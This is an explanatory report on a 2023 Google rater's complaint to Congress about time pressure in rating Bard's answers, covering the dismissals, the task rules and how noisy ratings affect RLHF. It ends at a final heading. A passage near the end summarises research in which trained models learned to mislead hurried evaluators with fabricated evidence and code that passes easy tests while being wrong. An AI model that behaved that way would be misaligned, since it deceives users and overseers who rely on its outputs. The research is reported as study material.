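# The 2023 complaint that time pressure on contract raters harmed Google Bard

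## The letter to Congress, the dismissals and the reinstatement

In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, a contract worker who judged the quality of Google's AI answers, wrote to two US senators that he and his colleagues had too little time to do the job properly. He warned that this could make Bard, Google's new chatbot, unreliable and even harmful to users. About two weeks later his employer, the Australian data company Appen, dismissed him and five other workers. In June it reinstated all six with back pay. The complaint concerned both labor conditions and product safety, and he made it when a dispute over pay was already under way.

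### Raters, Appen and Bard

A rater is paid to judge the quality of search results or AI answers against written guidelines. Google relied on raters long before it had a chatbot. Michigan Public's *Google's 'Ghost Workers' are demanding to be seen by the tech giant*, a 2023 report by NPR's Dara Kerr, describes the older work, in which raters confirm that a search for a carrot cake recipe brings up relevant results, or that an airfare advertisement does not appear beside a news story about a plane crash. Google said at least 10,000 people did this work worldwide. Danny Sullivan, its public liaison for Search, has called their feedback "a key part of our evaluation process".

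Google bought this labor through contractors. Appen hired and paid the raters, who worked from home on assignments from Google. Appen drew roughly a third of its revenue from Google, according to the Alphabet Workers Union, until Google ended the contract.

Bard, which Google opened to the public in March 2023 and later renamed Gemini, gave raters a new kind of material to judge. Developers commonly tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second system, the reward model, to predict such choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A company can also use ratings just to measure how well a product performs, and Google has said that its raters' scores do not directly affect its models' output.

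Google released Bard in a hurry. It had held back from putting this kind of AI into a consumer product until its rival OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report based on 18 current and former workers and internal documents, reports that senior leaders declared a "code red" that December. Employees said the leaders expected the public to forgive a product's shortcomings as long as Google called it an experiment. Staff who tried Bard before its release found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February one of them posted an internal note asking the company not to launch, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it.

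In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Google's head of AI governance, Jen Gennai, overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her own team had found that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai said that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. The two accounts differ over who decided, but in both, Google's reviewers raised risks before the release. Because these warnings came from inside Google and predate Stackhouse's letter, Bard's bad answers in its first months are weak evidence about raters in particular.

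*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) reports that contract workers began receiving AI tasks as early as January. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* cites a similar account from Insider, which said Google had prioritized chatbot answers over search results for at least some of its contract workers since that month. Some raters were therefore doing this work about two months before Bard opened. In May, Google extended the chatbot to 180 countries and territories.

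### The campaign for higher pay

Stackhouse's letter came a year into a public campaign over raters' wages. In 2022 raters began to find one another and organize online with help from the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), a union of Google employees and contractors that is part of the Communications Workers of America. Michigan Public recounts that in May of that year the union published an open letter to Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive in charge of Search and advertising, demanding a raise for raters. Appen's raters then earned roughly $10 to $13 an hour.

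The raters got their first raise in January 2023, which brought their pay to between $14 and $14.50 an hour, depending on seniority. On 1 February, raters flew in from around the country for a rally of about 50 people at Google's California headquarters. They brought a petition, which more than 850 raters eventually signed, asking Raghavan to meet them. Afterwards, Appen promised $15 an hour by the end of the year. *Google contractors get a raise*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits the union with both raises and reports that the second would benefit around 5,000 workers.

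In 2019 Google adopted a standard for its contractors' staff that set a minimum wage of $15 an hour and required benefits such as health care and sick leave. Google told NPR that the standard covered only people who worked on its assignments for at least 30 hours a week and had access to its corporate systems or campuses. Appen had capped its raters at 26 hours a week, and a couple of weeks after promising the second raise it lifted the cap to 29, one hour short of the threshold. Teresa Partain, a rater from Kansas who had done the job for more than seven years, said that people would be happy to work 30 hours if the benefits required it. Even at 30 hours, raters might not have qualified, because they also needed access to Google's systems or campuses.

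Stackhouse told NPR that raters supported billions of dollars of revenue and earned "less than your average fast food worker". Google responded that its suppliers managed all employment terms, and it repeated this answer after the dismissals.

### The letter of 15 May 2023

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held the first of a planned series of hearings on rules for AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Nobody testified for Google or for the people who rate or label data.

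Stackhouse addressed his letter to Blumenthal and Hawley and dated it 15 May, the day before the hearing. Blumenthal submitted it for the record. It is the last submission listed in the printed record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024; S. Hrg. 118-037), and appears at page 1481. It is also the only one listed under a person's name. The others came from organizations, including professional societies, a trade group and the AI company Stability AI. The letter's inclusion shows that the chair thought it worth printing, but printing it did not amount to investigating the claim.

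The list gives one author, "Stackhouse, Ed, Alphabet Workers Union member". In September 2023, Stackhouse (2023) said in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker* that he had written the letter "with the help of fellow union members". The Alphabet Workers Union's *AI and Labor* page also attributes it to one member, whom the union set out to "support and amplify". The union was posting about the subject on Twitter by the day of the hearing. That September, eight members of Congress cited the union's 16 May post in a letter to AI companies, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2023), as a source for the point that workers may have little time to judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe.

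Stackhouse told the senators that raters had to review material at a speed that someone else set. He predicted that this could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product, words that Alba quotes from the letter. He gave his reasoning in his September statement, writing that raters who cannot finish checking an answer in the time allowed score it as accurately as they can and move on, which "leaves dangerous gaps that could misinform or mislead users". He asked readers to imagine a future in which AI is the main source of information and gives out wrong medical advice or misstates a candidate's views. He did not describe a case in which a hurried rating had led to a harmful answer.

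Stackhouse was well placed to report the time pressure. By his own account he had been a Google rater for ten years, and raters know how many minutes a task allows and whether that is enough to check a claim. But the forecast depends on what Google did with the scores, which raters did not know. Contract workers told Alba that they had never heard directly from Google about the new AI work. They did not know where the answers on their screens came from or where their feedback went. Stackhouse could recognize a poor rating but could not tell whether Google's engineers discarded it, averaged it with others or trained a model on it.

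He also had something to gain. In September he was still earning $14.50 an hour, which he said was less than his daughter made at a fast food restaurant, and he belonged to a union that was pressing Google for better terms. The letter linked contractors' pay to the risk of a chatbot giving dangerous advice, which might well interest senators who had no particular interest in the pay itself. His motive does not make the complaint false, but it is a reason to be more cautious about his forecast than about his report of short deadlines. Workers showed Bloomberg documents with limits as low as three minutes, while the forecast had no such support.

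### Dismissal, charges and reinstatement

On 31 May, sixteen days after the date on the letter, Appen dismissed six raters on its AI projects, including Stackhouse, by email, citing "business conditions". The Alphabet Workers Union's press release *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023) reports that the workers had received a copy of an unsigned non-disclosure agreement minutes before the notice.

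The six did not believe the explanation. They told Alba that Appen had just sent them several emails offering bonuses for working longer hours on AI products. In the Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023), Michelle Curtis, another of the six, said the company was "screaming out to hire new workers" and asking colleagues to take on extra hours. Appen had also raised the weekly cap a few months earlier, which suggests that it needed more of its raters' time. This is good evidence against a general shortage of work. There could still have been a narrower business reason, such as the end of a particular project, but Appen never offered one in public. It did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about the matter or to NPR's earlier questions about pay.

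The workers' theory of the motive also has a gap, because only one of the six had written to the Senate. According to Alba, they alleged that Appen had dismissed them for organizing, because of Stackhouse's letter. In its releases, the union referred more broadly to workers who had criticized their conditions in public. Issie Lapowsky's article on the dismissals, published in the magazine Fast Company on 9 June, was headlined "They Helped Score a Raise for Google AI 'Raters.' Then They Were Terminated." If Appen did mean to punish anyone, the pay campaign would explain the choice of these six people at least as well as the letter does, and the timing fits either motive.

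On 14 June the union filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles complaints of illegal retaliation against workers who organize. US labor law protects employees who act together over pay and conditions, whether or not their employer recognizes a union. The charges alleged that the companies had retaliated against the workers for organizing, forbidden them to discuss the dismissals publicly, and threatened that wages might fall if they unionized.

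The union named Google and Appen as joint employers. Joint employers share control over the same workers' terms of employment, and both can be held liable for a breach. Google told Alba that it "is simply not the employer of any of these workers" and that its suppliers decide the workers' pay, hours, tasks and dismissals. It called the dispute a matter between Appen and its staff, and said it respected the right of Appen's employees to join a union. Joint-employer cases depend on control over matters such as tasks, and Google's claim that its suppliers decide them is hard to reconcile with NPR's report that raters received their assignments directly from Google.

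The labor board has ruled against Google on this question for other groups of contract workers. Casar (2024), writing with dozens of other members of Congress, cited a January 2024 finding that Google helped set the essential terms of employment for YouTube Music staff at the contractor Cognizant, and so had to bargain with them. CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable* reports another decision against the company for refusing to bargain with the union about staff at the contractor Accenture. Neither decision covered Appen's raters, and the board might have decided differently in their case because of their hours, supervision and tasks.

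On 23 June, nine days after the union filed the charges, Appen's human resources department wrote to tell the six workers that they would get their jobs back, with back pay. "Holy cow! This was unexpected," Stackhouse said in the union's release. Curtis said she would not have got her job back if she had acted alone. The union had earlier won a similar result for Shannon Wait, a worker at a Google data center whom the contractor Modis had dismissed after she spoke about working conditions.

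The union has since described the raters as "illegally fired", which is its own judgment. The reinstatement does not prove it, because an employer may reinstate people either because it expects to lose a case or because six part-time wages cost less than lawyers and bad publicity. Appen did not say which reason applied. The labor board's public docket for the charge, the NLRB's *Google LLC and Appen as Joint Employers* (2023), lists an allegation of unlawful discharge. It shows the case as open, contains no document except the charge, and records no ruling that Appen or Google retaliated against anyone. According to a note on it, the docket does not show every action in a case, so the charge may have been settled privately or withdrawn. A second charge against the same two companies, dated 29 January 2024 in the NLRB's *Google LLC and Appen as joint employers* (2024), is a separate case about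 workplace rules that allegedly coerced employees.

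## The rating task: instructions, time limits and penalties

Stackhouse's complaint to the senators was about longer answers in particular, according to the Washington Post's *Raters helped train Google's AI. But after speaking out, they were fired* (2023). The time raters needed depended on how thoroughly Google wanted them to check an answer. In instructions that contract workers gave Bloomberg, Google asked for less checking than Stackhouse thought necessary.

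### From prompt to rating

Raters saw a user's prompt with two chatbot answers and had to pick the better one. The tasks did not name Bard, according to Search Engine Land's summary of Insider's report. Alba reports that one Appen rater had to compare two answers about the latest news on Florida's ban on gender-affirming care and rate them for helpfulness and relevance.

Raters judged helpfulness using six-point guidelines, which covered qualities such as how specific, up to date and coherent an answer was. They also had to make sure that the answer did not contain "harmful, offensive, or overly sexual content" or "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information". Google told them to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", though a thorough search for inaccuracies could take hours. They did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when assessing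 helpfulness.

The rater then chose a rating on what Google called a sliding scale and submitted it before time ran out. Each task also had a comments field, the raters' only direct way to tell Google anything. A rater could presumably have used it to say that a rating was a guess, but writing the comment would have taken some of the few minutes allowed for the task.

Some answers were bad enough to judge at a glance. One prompt asked for the best words the user could make from the letters k, e, g, a, o, g and w. The chatbot listed "wagon" and then "WOKE" 42 times. The repetition is obvious, but it is easier to miss that "wagon" is also wrong, because the prompt did not include an n. Such errors are harder to find in a long answer about history or medicine, where a rater usually has to look something up.

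### Which errors the guidelines tolerated

Google gave raters a sample answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" that dated the film "Moonwalker" to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines described the date as "verifiably incorrect" but "minor in the context of answering the question". This is a reasonable rule for judging helpfulness, since someone who asks who Michael Jackson was doesn't need the exact year of one film. Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Alba that it was "still troubling" for the chatbot to get such facts wrong, because its answers would look correct when they were not.

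The example also leaves out the step that takes the most time, which is finding the mistakes. Google had already found the mistake and only asked raters to accept that it was minor. In a live task, raters had to find the mistakes themselves before deciding how much each one mattered.

Another example in the instructions dealt with lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, and with evidence that a rater could use to determine the right dosage. A mistake could injure someone. The example seems to belong to a different kind of task, described in Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, in which the rater received a question, the chatbot's response, and a few AI-generated sentences with their sources. Google warned that the sentences might misrepresent a source or add information that was not in it. The rater did not have to search for evidence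 but did have to read it closely, and could establish only that an answer matched its source. The rater could not detect a wrong dose in the source by this comparison.

As Alba reports the wording, Google waived the rigorous fact check for ratings of helpfulness, so it would be unfair to say that Google told raters not to bother checking drug doses. But the instruction to rely on current knowledge or a quick search applied to misleading content in general, and a rater could meet a medical question in an ordinary comparison of two answers. The six current contract workers who spoke to Alba said they had to assess subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise. A pharmacist might know enough to spot a dangerous dose of lisinopril, but most raters would have needed to search.

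Google replied that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating something else, such as tone or presentation. That could well be true of some tasks, and three minutes may be enough to judge tone. But the reply doesn't apply to the tasks in which Google expressly asked raters to look for inaccurate information.

### How long raters had

The published time limits come from documents and raters' accounts. Michelle Curtis, one of the six raters whom Appen dismissed, told the Washington Post that a rater might have five minutes for a detailed answer about the origins of the Civil War. Stackhouse gave his first figure to The Register, a British technology news site, in June 2023. Meyer (2023), in *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it*, quotes him as saying that raters could get "just two minutes" for something that took 15 to verify. In September he said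 raters had two or three minutes for work that needed ten.

| Time limit | Task | What the work needed, according to raters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds to several minutes | Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | Up to "three hours of research" for a 60-second task | Raters who spoke to Insider, in Search Engine Land |
| As little as 3 minutes | Auditing an AI answer | No figure | Documents seen by Bloomberg, in Alba |
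| 5 minutes | Evaluating a detailed answer on the origins of the Civil War | More than is "humanly possible" in the time | Michelle Curtis, in the Washington Post |
| 2 minutes | Verifying a Bard answer | 15 minutes | Ed Stackhouse in June 2023, in Meyer |
| 2 or 3 minutes | Verifying the accuracy of an AI answer | 10 minutes | Stackhouse, September 2023 |

The three-minute figure is the most reliable because it comes from documents. The others do not contradict it, since limits varied from task to task. Stackhouse said that the timing seemed random. His two estimates differ partly because in June he described what a rater "can be" given, which sounds like a bad case, and in September he described what raters faced "many times". None of these sources gives the average limit or the share of tasks with too little time, so it is unclear how common two-minute limits were.

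The raters' estimates of the time they needed are harder to assess, because much of the gap between those estimates and the time limits comes from a disagreement over how much checking a rating required. Stackhouse was counting the minutes it would take to verify an answer, while Google had asked for a quick search. A rater who knew some American history might have judged the Civil War answer in five minutes without looking anything up, which would have met Google's standard but not Stackhouse's.

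A rough time budget shows how little checking even the lower standard allowed. Stackhouse told The Register that, for example, an answer about a business would require him to check when it was founded, what it made and who ran it. *Google Bard AI fact checker gives damning statement*, a summary of the interview, repeats the example. The figures that follow are illustrative assumptions and do not come from Google or the raters.

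Suppose two answers about a company each have 150 words and three factual claims. A rater who reads 240 words a minute needs 75 seconds to read both answers, 15 seconds to choose and submit a rating, and 45 seconds to look up each claim.

- With a 60-second limit, the rater cannot finish reading.
- With two minutes, 30 seconds remain after reading and rating, which is too short for a single search.
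- With three minutes, the rater can check two of the six claims.
- With five minutes, the rater can check four.
- Checking all six takes six minutes.

On the same assumptions, a rater could check about 11 claims in ten minutes, so Stackhouse's September estimate is plausible for a pair of longer answers. The result depends heavily on the 45 seconds assumed for each claim. A rater might check several claims with one good web page, but a claim about why a war began could take far longer. Stackhouse also mentioned a question about the side effects of a prescription drug and asked, "What if I get one wrong?" Each side effect listed in an answer is a separate claim.

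### Penalties for slow work and for returned tasks

A rater who ran out of time could keep working, but according to Stackhouse, an automated system could lock the account of a rater who took too long. The rater then had no paid work until someone fixed the problem, days or weeks later. A rater who earned $14.50 an hour and worked the maximum of 29 hours a week would lose about $420 in a week's lockout, compared with the 73 cents or so earned for three minutes' work.

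Appen's raters could also "release" a task, or hand it back without rating it. Stackhouse said that raters had permission to do this when a task allowed too little time. But the same automated system could also lock them out for too many releases. A rater who kept getting tasks with short time limits could not safely overrun or release all of them, and would have to submit some ratings on time whether or not they had finished checking the answers.

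Raters who spoke to Insider said they ended up guessing, especially on technical subjects they did not know well. Stackhouse said, more mildly, that raters scored as accurately as they could. The two accounts are compatible, because a rater who has read both answers and checked two of six claims is making a partly informed guess.

Grading may have discouraged careless guesses. Toni Allen, a rater from Oklahoma and the secretary of the Alphabet Workers Union, wrote in 2024 that Google determined "the ratings we're graded against". If Appen's raters were graded similarly in 2023, a careless guess could have counted against them. Grading would not have given them more time, though, and it could also have encouraged them to choose whatever they thought the grader expected.

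Stackhouse did not say how many of Appen's raters had lost access to work. The best figures on suspensions come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey of 160 US data workers at 28 contractors, including Appen, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. Of the 69% who had to meet an average estimated time (AET), more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% escalated or skipped tasks for this reason at least occasionally, and 33% did so frequently every week. Nearly a third of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay while suspended.

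These numbers make Stackhouse's account more believable, but they do not confirm it. The researchers recruited people through social media and workers' networks two years after his letter, which probably attracted those with grievances. The suspensions were for various reasons, and most respondents worked for other companies. One of them, a rater at the contractor Telus, said they understood that a rater who spent ten minutes on a five-minute task would be paid for only five.

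Google disputed part of what the raters said. It told Alba that AI did not automatically flag workers for exceeding their time targets, and that Appen was responsible for all performance reviews. This denial concerned how slow raters were identified and leaves open whether they lost work for being slow. Stackhouse called the software behind the warnings and lockouts "a type of AI", but he could see only the warnings and lockouts themselves. A simple rule that counted overdue and returned tasks would have looked the same to him and given raters the same reason to hurry.

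### Who set the limits

Google said that Appen decided its raters' working conditions, including their tasks, but Google did not mention the time limit on a task in its statements to the Washington Post or to Alba.

In *I'm paid $14 an hour to rate AI-generated Google search results* (2024), an opinion article for Fortune, Allen wrote that "Google assigns our time limits." She described logging into Google's own portal to collect each task, then working against a timer under Google's guidelines. By then most of the search results she rated were AI-generated, and she too said she had less time than the job required.

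Allen's account is good evidence that the limits reached raters through Google's system, but weaker evidence about who chose them, because raters see the time limit and not who set it. She was also writing a year after Stackhouse's letter, about search results rather than Bard, and as an officer of a union that wanted Google to accept responsibility for its contractors' staff. Still, she made a specific claim about time limits, while Google made general statements about working conditions.

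Both accounts could be accurate. Google may have set a time limit for each kind of task, while Appen decided who received the tasks and what happened to slow raters. This would fit Google's remark that Appen handled performance reviews. Each company would then have controlled part of the pressure on raters, which would help the union's joint-employer claim.

Contractors can also have their own reasons to demand speed. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, a worker at Digitive, a staffing firm, recalled a meeting with "the guy in charge of all rating projects for Google". He warned staff that they would lose their jobs unless they got their times down, because "we don't have this project yet". The worker did not say which company employed the man, but he sounds as if he worked for a contractor still trying to win Google's business. Such a contractor might push its raters to work faster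 than the client's limit required.

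## How hurried ratings can affect a chatbot

A hurried rating can harm users only if Google acts on it. In its reply to Alba, Google said that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and were "by no means the only way we promote accuracy". It also said that raters used a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models". So Google used the ratings in some way to improve its models, and its defense depends on what it meant by "directly".

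### What a company can do with a rating

A developer can use ratings to test a new version of a chatbot as well as to train a reward model. Raters compare the new version's answers with the current version's, and the developer releases the new version if they prefer its answers often enough. Some ratings may have no effect, for instance because the developer throws them out as unreliable.

Google's reply best fits ratings used for testing, since these affect which version the public gets without changing any version's answers. But ratings used to train a reward model also affect the chatbot only through that model, so an engineer could fairly call their effect indirect.

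Google's later statements also describe using ratings for testing. In December 2024, a spokesperson said that ratings, in aggregate, help Google measure how well its systems work, according to Android Authority. Google gave the Guardian much the same answer in September 2025 about raters at GlobalLogic, another of its contractors. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), on casilli.fr, reproduces that statement.

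Google's 2023 statements about Bard are more compatible with the use of ratings in training. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, the February post that announced the chatbot, Google promised to combine outside feedback with internal testing so that answers would meet a high standard of quality and safety, which could mean training or evaluation. Google was more specific in its information for Bard users. In a passage quoted by Chipp.in, a technology news site, it explained that reviewers' ratings and rewritten answers helped improve its generative models. Those reviewers checked samples of users' conversations for inaccurate or harmful answers, and they may not have been Appen's raters.

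Other people also shaped Bard by writing answers for it. Workers at the contractor Accenture told Alba that they answered prompts themselves, writing a Shakespearean poem about dragons one day and debugging code another. Search Engine Land reports that Google also asked its own employees to spend two to four hours testing Bard, which could include rewriting its answers. Developers commonly train chatbots to imitate such examples, so Appen's raters were at most one influence among several.

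Google tells the public that a rating does not directly affect how a page ranks in its search engine and that ratings serve to measure its systems. Yet Google's Pandu Nayak testified in the antitrust case against the company that one of its search systems, RankEmbed, uses 70 days of search logs plus raters' scores, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. Both accounts can be true if Google never places a page by its own rating but uses many ratings to build the system that places pages. A similar arrangement for Bard would be consistent with the reply to Alba. These statements do not establish how Appen's ratings were used, which may have differed from task to task.

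### Random mistakes

A reward model gives every answer a numerical score. Developers usually connect the scores to raters' choices with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a 50% probability that a rater prefers A. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If a share p of raters prefers A, the learned gap rA − rB is ln(p / (1 − p)).

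Suppose 90% of raters would choose the better of two answers if they had enough time. The learned gap between the two answers' scores is then ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.20. Now suppose haste flips 20% of the choices at random. The better answer keeps 80% of its 90% and gains 20% of the other answer's 10%, which makes 74%. The learned gap falls to about 1.05. The better answer still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below 50%.

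Random guessing has the same effect. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model of careless rating in which a rater either judges a comparison with full care or tosses a coin. In the example, tossing a coin on 40% of comparisons would also lower the share to 74%, because half of the tosses give the wrong answer.

Noisy ratings can change how often a chatbot gives the better of two answers because its training is a compromise. The developer rewards high-scoring answers but penalizes the chatbot for straying too far from its earlier behavior. If that penalty has a weight of 1 and the chatbot used to give both answers equally often, ideal training would have it give the better one 90% of the time after careful ratings and 74% after noisy ones. Collecting more noisy ratings would make the 74% figure more precise but would not raise it to 90%.

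If Google used the ratings only to compare versions, random errors in them would mainly waste effort. A new version that careful raters preferred 55% of the time would win 53% of comparisons under the same noise, so Google would need nearly three times as many ratings to detect the difference as reliably.

Google researchers later measured how much random error training can withstand. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated one model's choices between outputs as correct, deliberately corrupted between 5% and 50% of them, and trained a much smaller model on the result. They did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for replies in a dialogue. They then counted how often the first model chose the smaller model's output from after this training over its output from before.

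When fewer than 30% of the choices were wrong, another 10 percentage points of error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the choices were wrong, and did harm only when they were completely random. The researchers cite earlier work in which 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences were wrong, so the 20% in the example above is realistic.

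Raters who sometimes guess would weaken the training long before they ruined it, which is fairly good news for Google. But the researchers simulated the errors instead of hurrying real people, and they trained directly on the choices, without a separate reward model. They also tested only errors that didn't favor one kind of answer over another. They flipped choices at random, made mistakes more likely when two answers were close in quality, or added random error to the scores. All three methods did similar damage at the same error rate.

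### Mistakes that lean one way

Suppose raters compare a true answer with a false but more fluent one, and the true answer is chosen by 90% of those who check the answers but only 30% of those who don't. If a share u of comparisons goes unchecked, raters choose the true answer 0.9 − 0.6u of the time, which is less than half once u passes two thirds. Above that point, the reward model learns to score the false answer higher, and further ratings of the same kind reinforce the error.

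A time limit can determine which side of that line the raters are on. The earlier time budget was for two answers with six factual claims between them. Suppose one claim is false and the rater picks claims to check at random. The comparison counts as checked if the rater picks the false one.

| Time limit | Claims checked | Share choosing the true answer | Learned gap, true minus false |
|---|---|---|---|
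| 2 minutes | 0 of 6 | 30% | −0.85 |
| 3 minutes | 2 of 6 | 50% | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 4 of 6 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 6 minutes | 6 of 6 | 90% | 2.20 |

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the 30%. If raters who skipped the check split evenly instead, the true answer would never fall below half. False answers can also be clumsy enough to lose without any checking, like the list that repeated "WOKE" 42 times. So short deadlines would cause the harm Stackhouse predicted only if hurried raters tended to like something that false answers have.

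Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite several studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, agreeable or long. Their experiment tested whether RLHF makes a model better at exploiting this kind of weakness. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs, then had people judge the output from before and after the training.

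In the reading task, 35 hired evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. The model picked one answer and argued for it. The evaluators had the passage in front of them, but it was about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) long and would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

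| Task | What the training rewarded | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Answers that people approved with no time limit | +6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading | Answers like those preferred on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots | +9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | Programs that passed the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% |

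People approved more of the output in every case, but its correctness barely improved. In the first reading experiment, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance. The trained models produced more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics, and internally consistent arguments for wrong answers.

The programming experiment is the closest match to Stackhouse's worry. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because their evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests per program. The model learned to write programs that passed such quick checks. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed on the first test. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved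 and misled people far less.

However, Wen and colleagues never varied the three-minute and ten-minute limits, so they cannot tell how much better the evaluators would have done with more time. The reward model trained on unhurried judgements also produced a misleading chatbot, which suggests that longer deadlines for Appen's raters would not have fully solved the problem. The models were also small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters each.

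Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give another reason to doubt that rating errors cancel out. In *Position*, they looked for people who gave conflicting scores to identical or very similar material. One person scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In a set of prompts rated for harmfulness on a 100-point scale, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

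Inconsistent raters in that collection therefore tended to be lenient. Random scoring may explain this, since random scores average about 50 and would lower the rating of anything clearly dangerous. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model. They mention that time pressure encourages snap judgements but did not measure it.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that sustained stress at work can change what raters reward, and that averaging their ratings does not remove the change if it pushes many raters the same way. Companies often look for bad ratings by checking whether raters agree with one another, which would miss an error they all share. A short deadline could produce such an error because it applies to everyone who gets the task. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan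 for testing it, but it is mainly about emotional strain and does not measure time pressure.

### Whether less time makes ratings worse

However, in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (2016), Maddalena and colleagues reported benefits from limiting the time people had to judge whether a document was relevant to a search. Google's raters did similar work before Bard, and the finding shows that setting a short limit is not careless in itself.

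The relevance finding probably also applies to some chatbot tasks. A rater can usually judge relevance from the page itself, so extra time helps little once they know what the document is about. The same goes for tone and presentation, which Google said some raters may have been judging. But a rater who must decide whether a drug dose is right needs information from elsewhere, and a tighter limit removes the time to find it. The relevance finding is therefore weak evidence against Stackhouse's complaint when the task is rating long factual answers.

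The ideal experiment would have similar groups of raters judge the same chatbot answers under different time limits, compare their choices with careful fact checks, and train a model on each set of ratings. Gao and colleagues measured what happens after ratings are wrong, and Wen and colleagues measured how training changes what evaluators accept under a fixed time limit, but neither experiment shows that a shorter limit leads to worse ratings.

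### Remedies that researchers have tested

A company could have experts recheck some of each rater's work. Liu and colleagues calculated how many ratings an expert would need to inspect to distinguish a fully careful rater from a less careful one. For three of the four collections of preferences they studied, the number was 100 to 500 per rater, even on optimistic assumptions, because many comparisons were close calls on which careful people disagree. If a rater produces 1,000 ratings a week, the company might as well pay the experts to do the rating. Checking should be cheaper where one answer contains a plain factual error, because an expert can establish who was right.

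The same researchers recommend showing raters some comparisons twice. A rater who picks at random will contradict themselves half the time, while a careful rater rarely will. This check needs no expert and, in their calculations, often identifies careless raters with fewer inspected ratings. But it would miss the kind of error that matters most here, such as always picking the more confident answer, because a rater who does that is consistent.

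They also analyzed bonuses for good work. In their mathematical model, pay that rises steadily with measured quality comes close to the ideal arrangement with fewer checks than an all-or-nothing bonus needs. They assume that raters can do better by trying harder, which is doubtful when raters are short of time. Wen and colleagues paid their reading evaluators $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The evaluators used the full three minutes on average and still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers.

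Companies can also find careless raters by hiding test questions in the work that they already know the answers to. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tried two kinds on 90 paid annotators. Some were obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Others were ordinary comparisons on which a reward model was very confident. People who got all the test questions right also did better on the rest of the work, and the difference was larger with the ordinary comparisons.

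Realistic test questions are useful for deciding whose ratings to trust, but less useful for finding out whether a deadline is too short, because the method deliberately selects easy comparisons. A rater could pass every one at a glance and still miss a false date in a long answer. A reward model that had already learned to favor fluent but incorrect answers might also mark the wrong answers as correct in the test, although the researchers suggest having experts review the questions.

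Developers can also clean up ratings after collecting them. Gao and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the two answers were close in quality, which improved the trained model even when they removed more than half the data. Discarding these comparisons did not help when the mistakes were spread randomly across easy and hard comparisons. They also measured closeness with their perfect judge, which a real company does not have. Keeping the model closer to its original behavior generally did not help and sometimes made things worse.

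AI can help people check answers, for example by criticizing an answer or splitting a long one into parts that a person can verify. Wen and colleagues note that few studies had tried such help on subtle, misleading errors. They tested an automated detector that looks for signs of a wrong answer in a model's internal activity. It had been nearly perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own model, which had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF.

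## Questions from Congress and later complaints by raters

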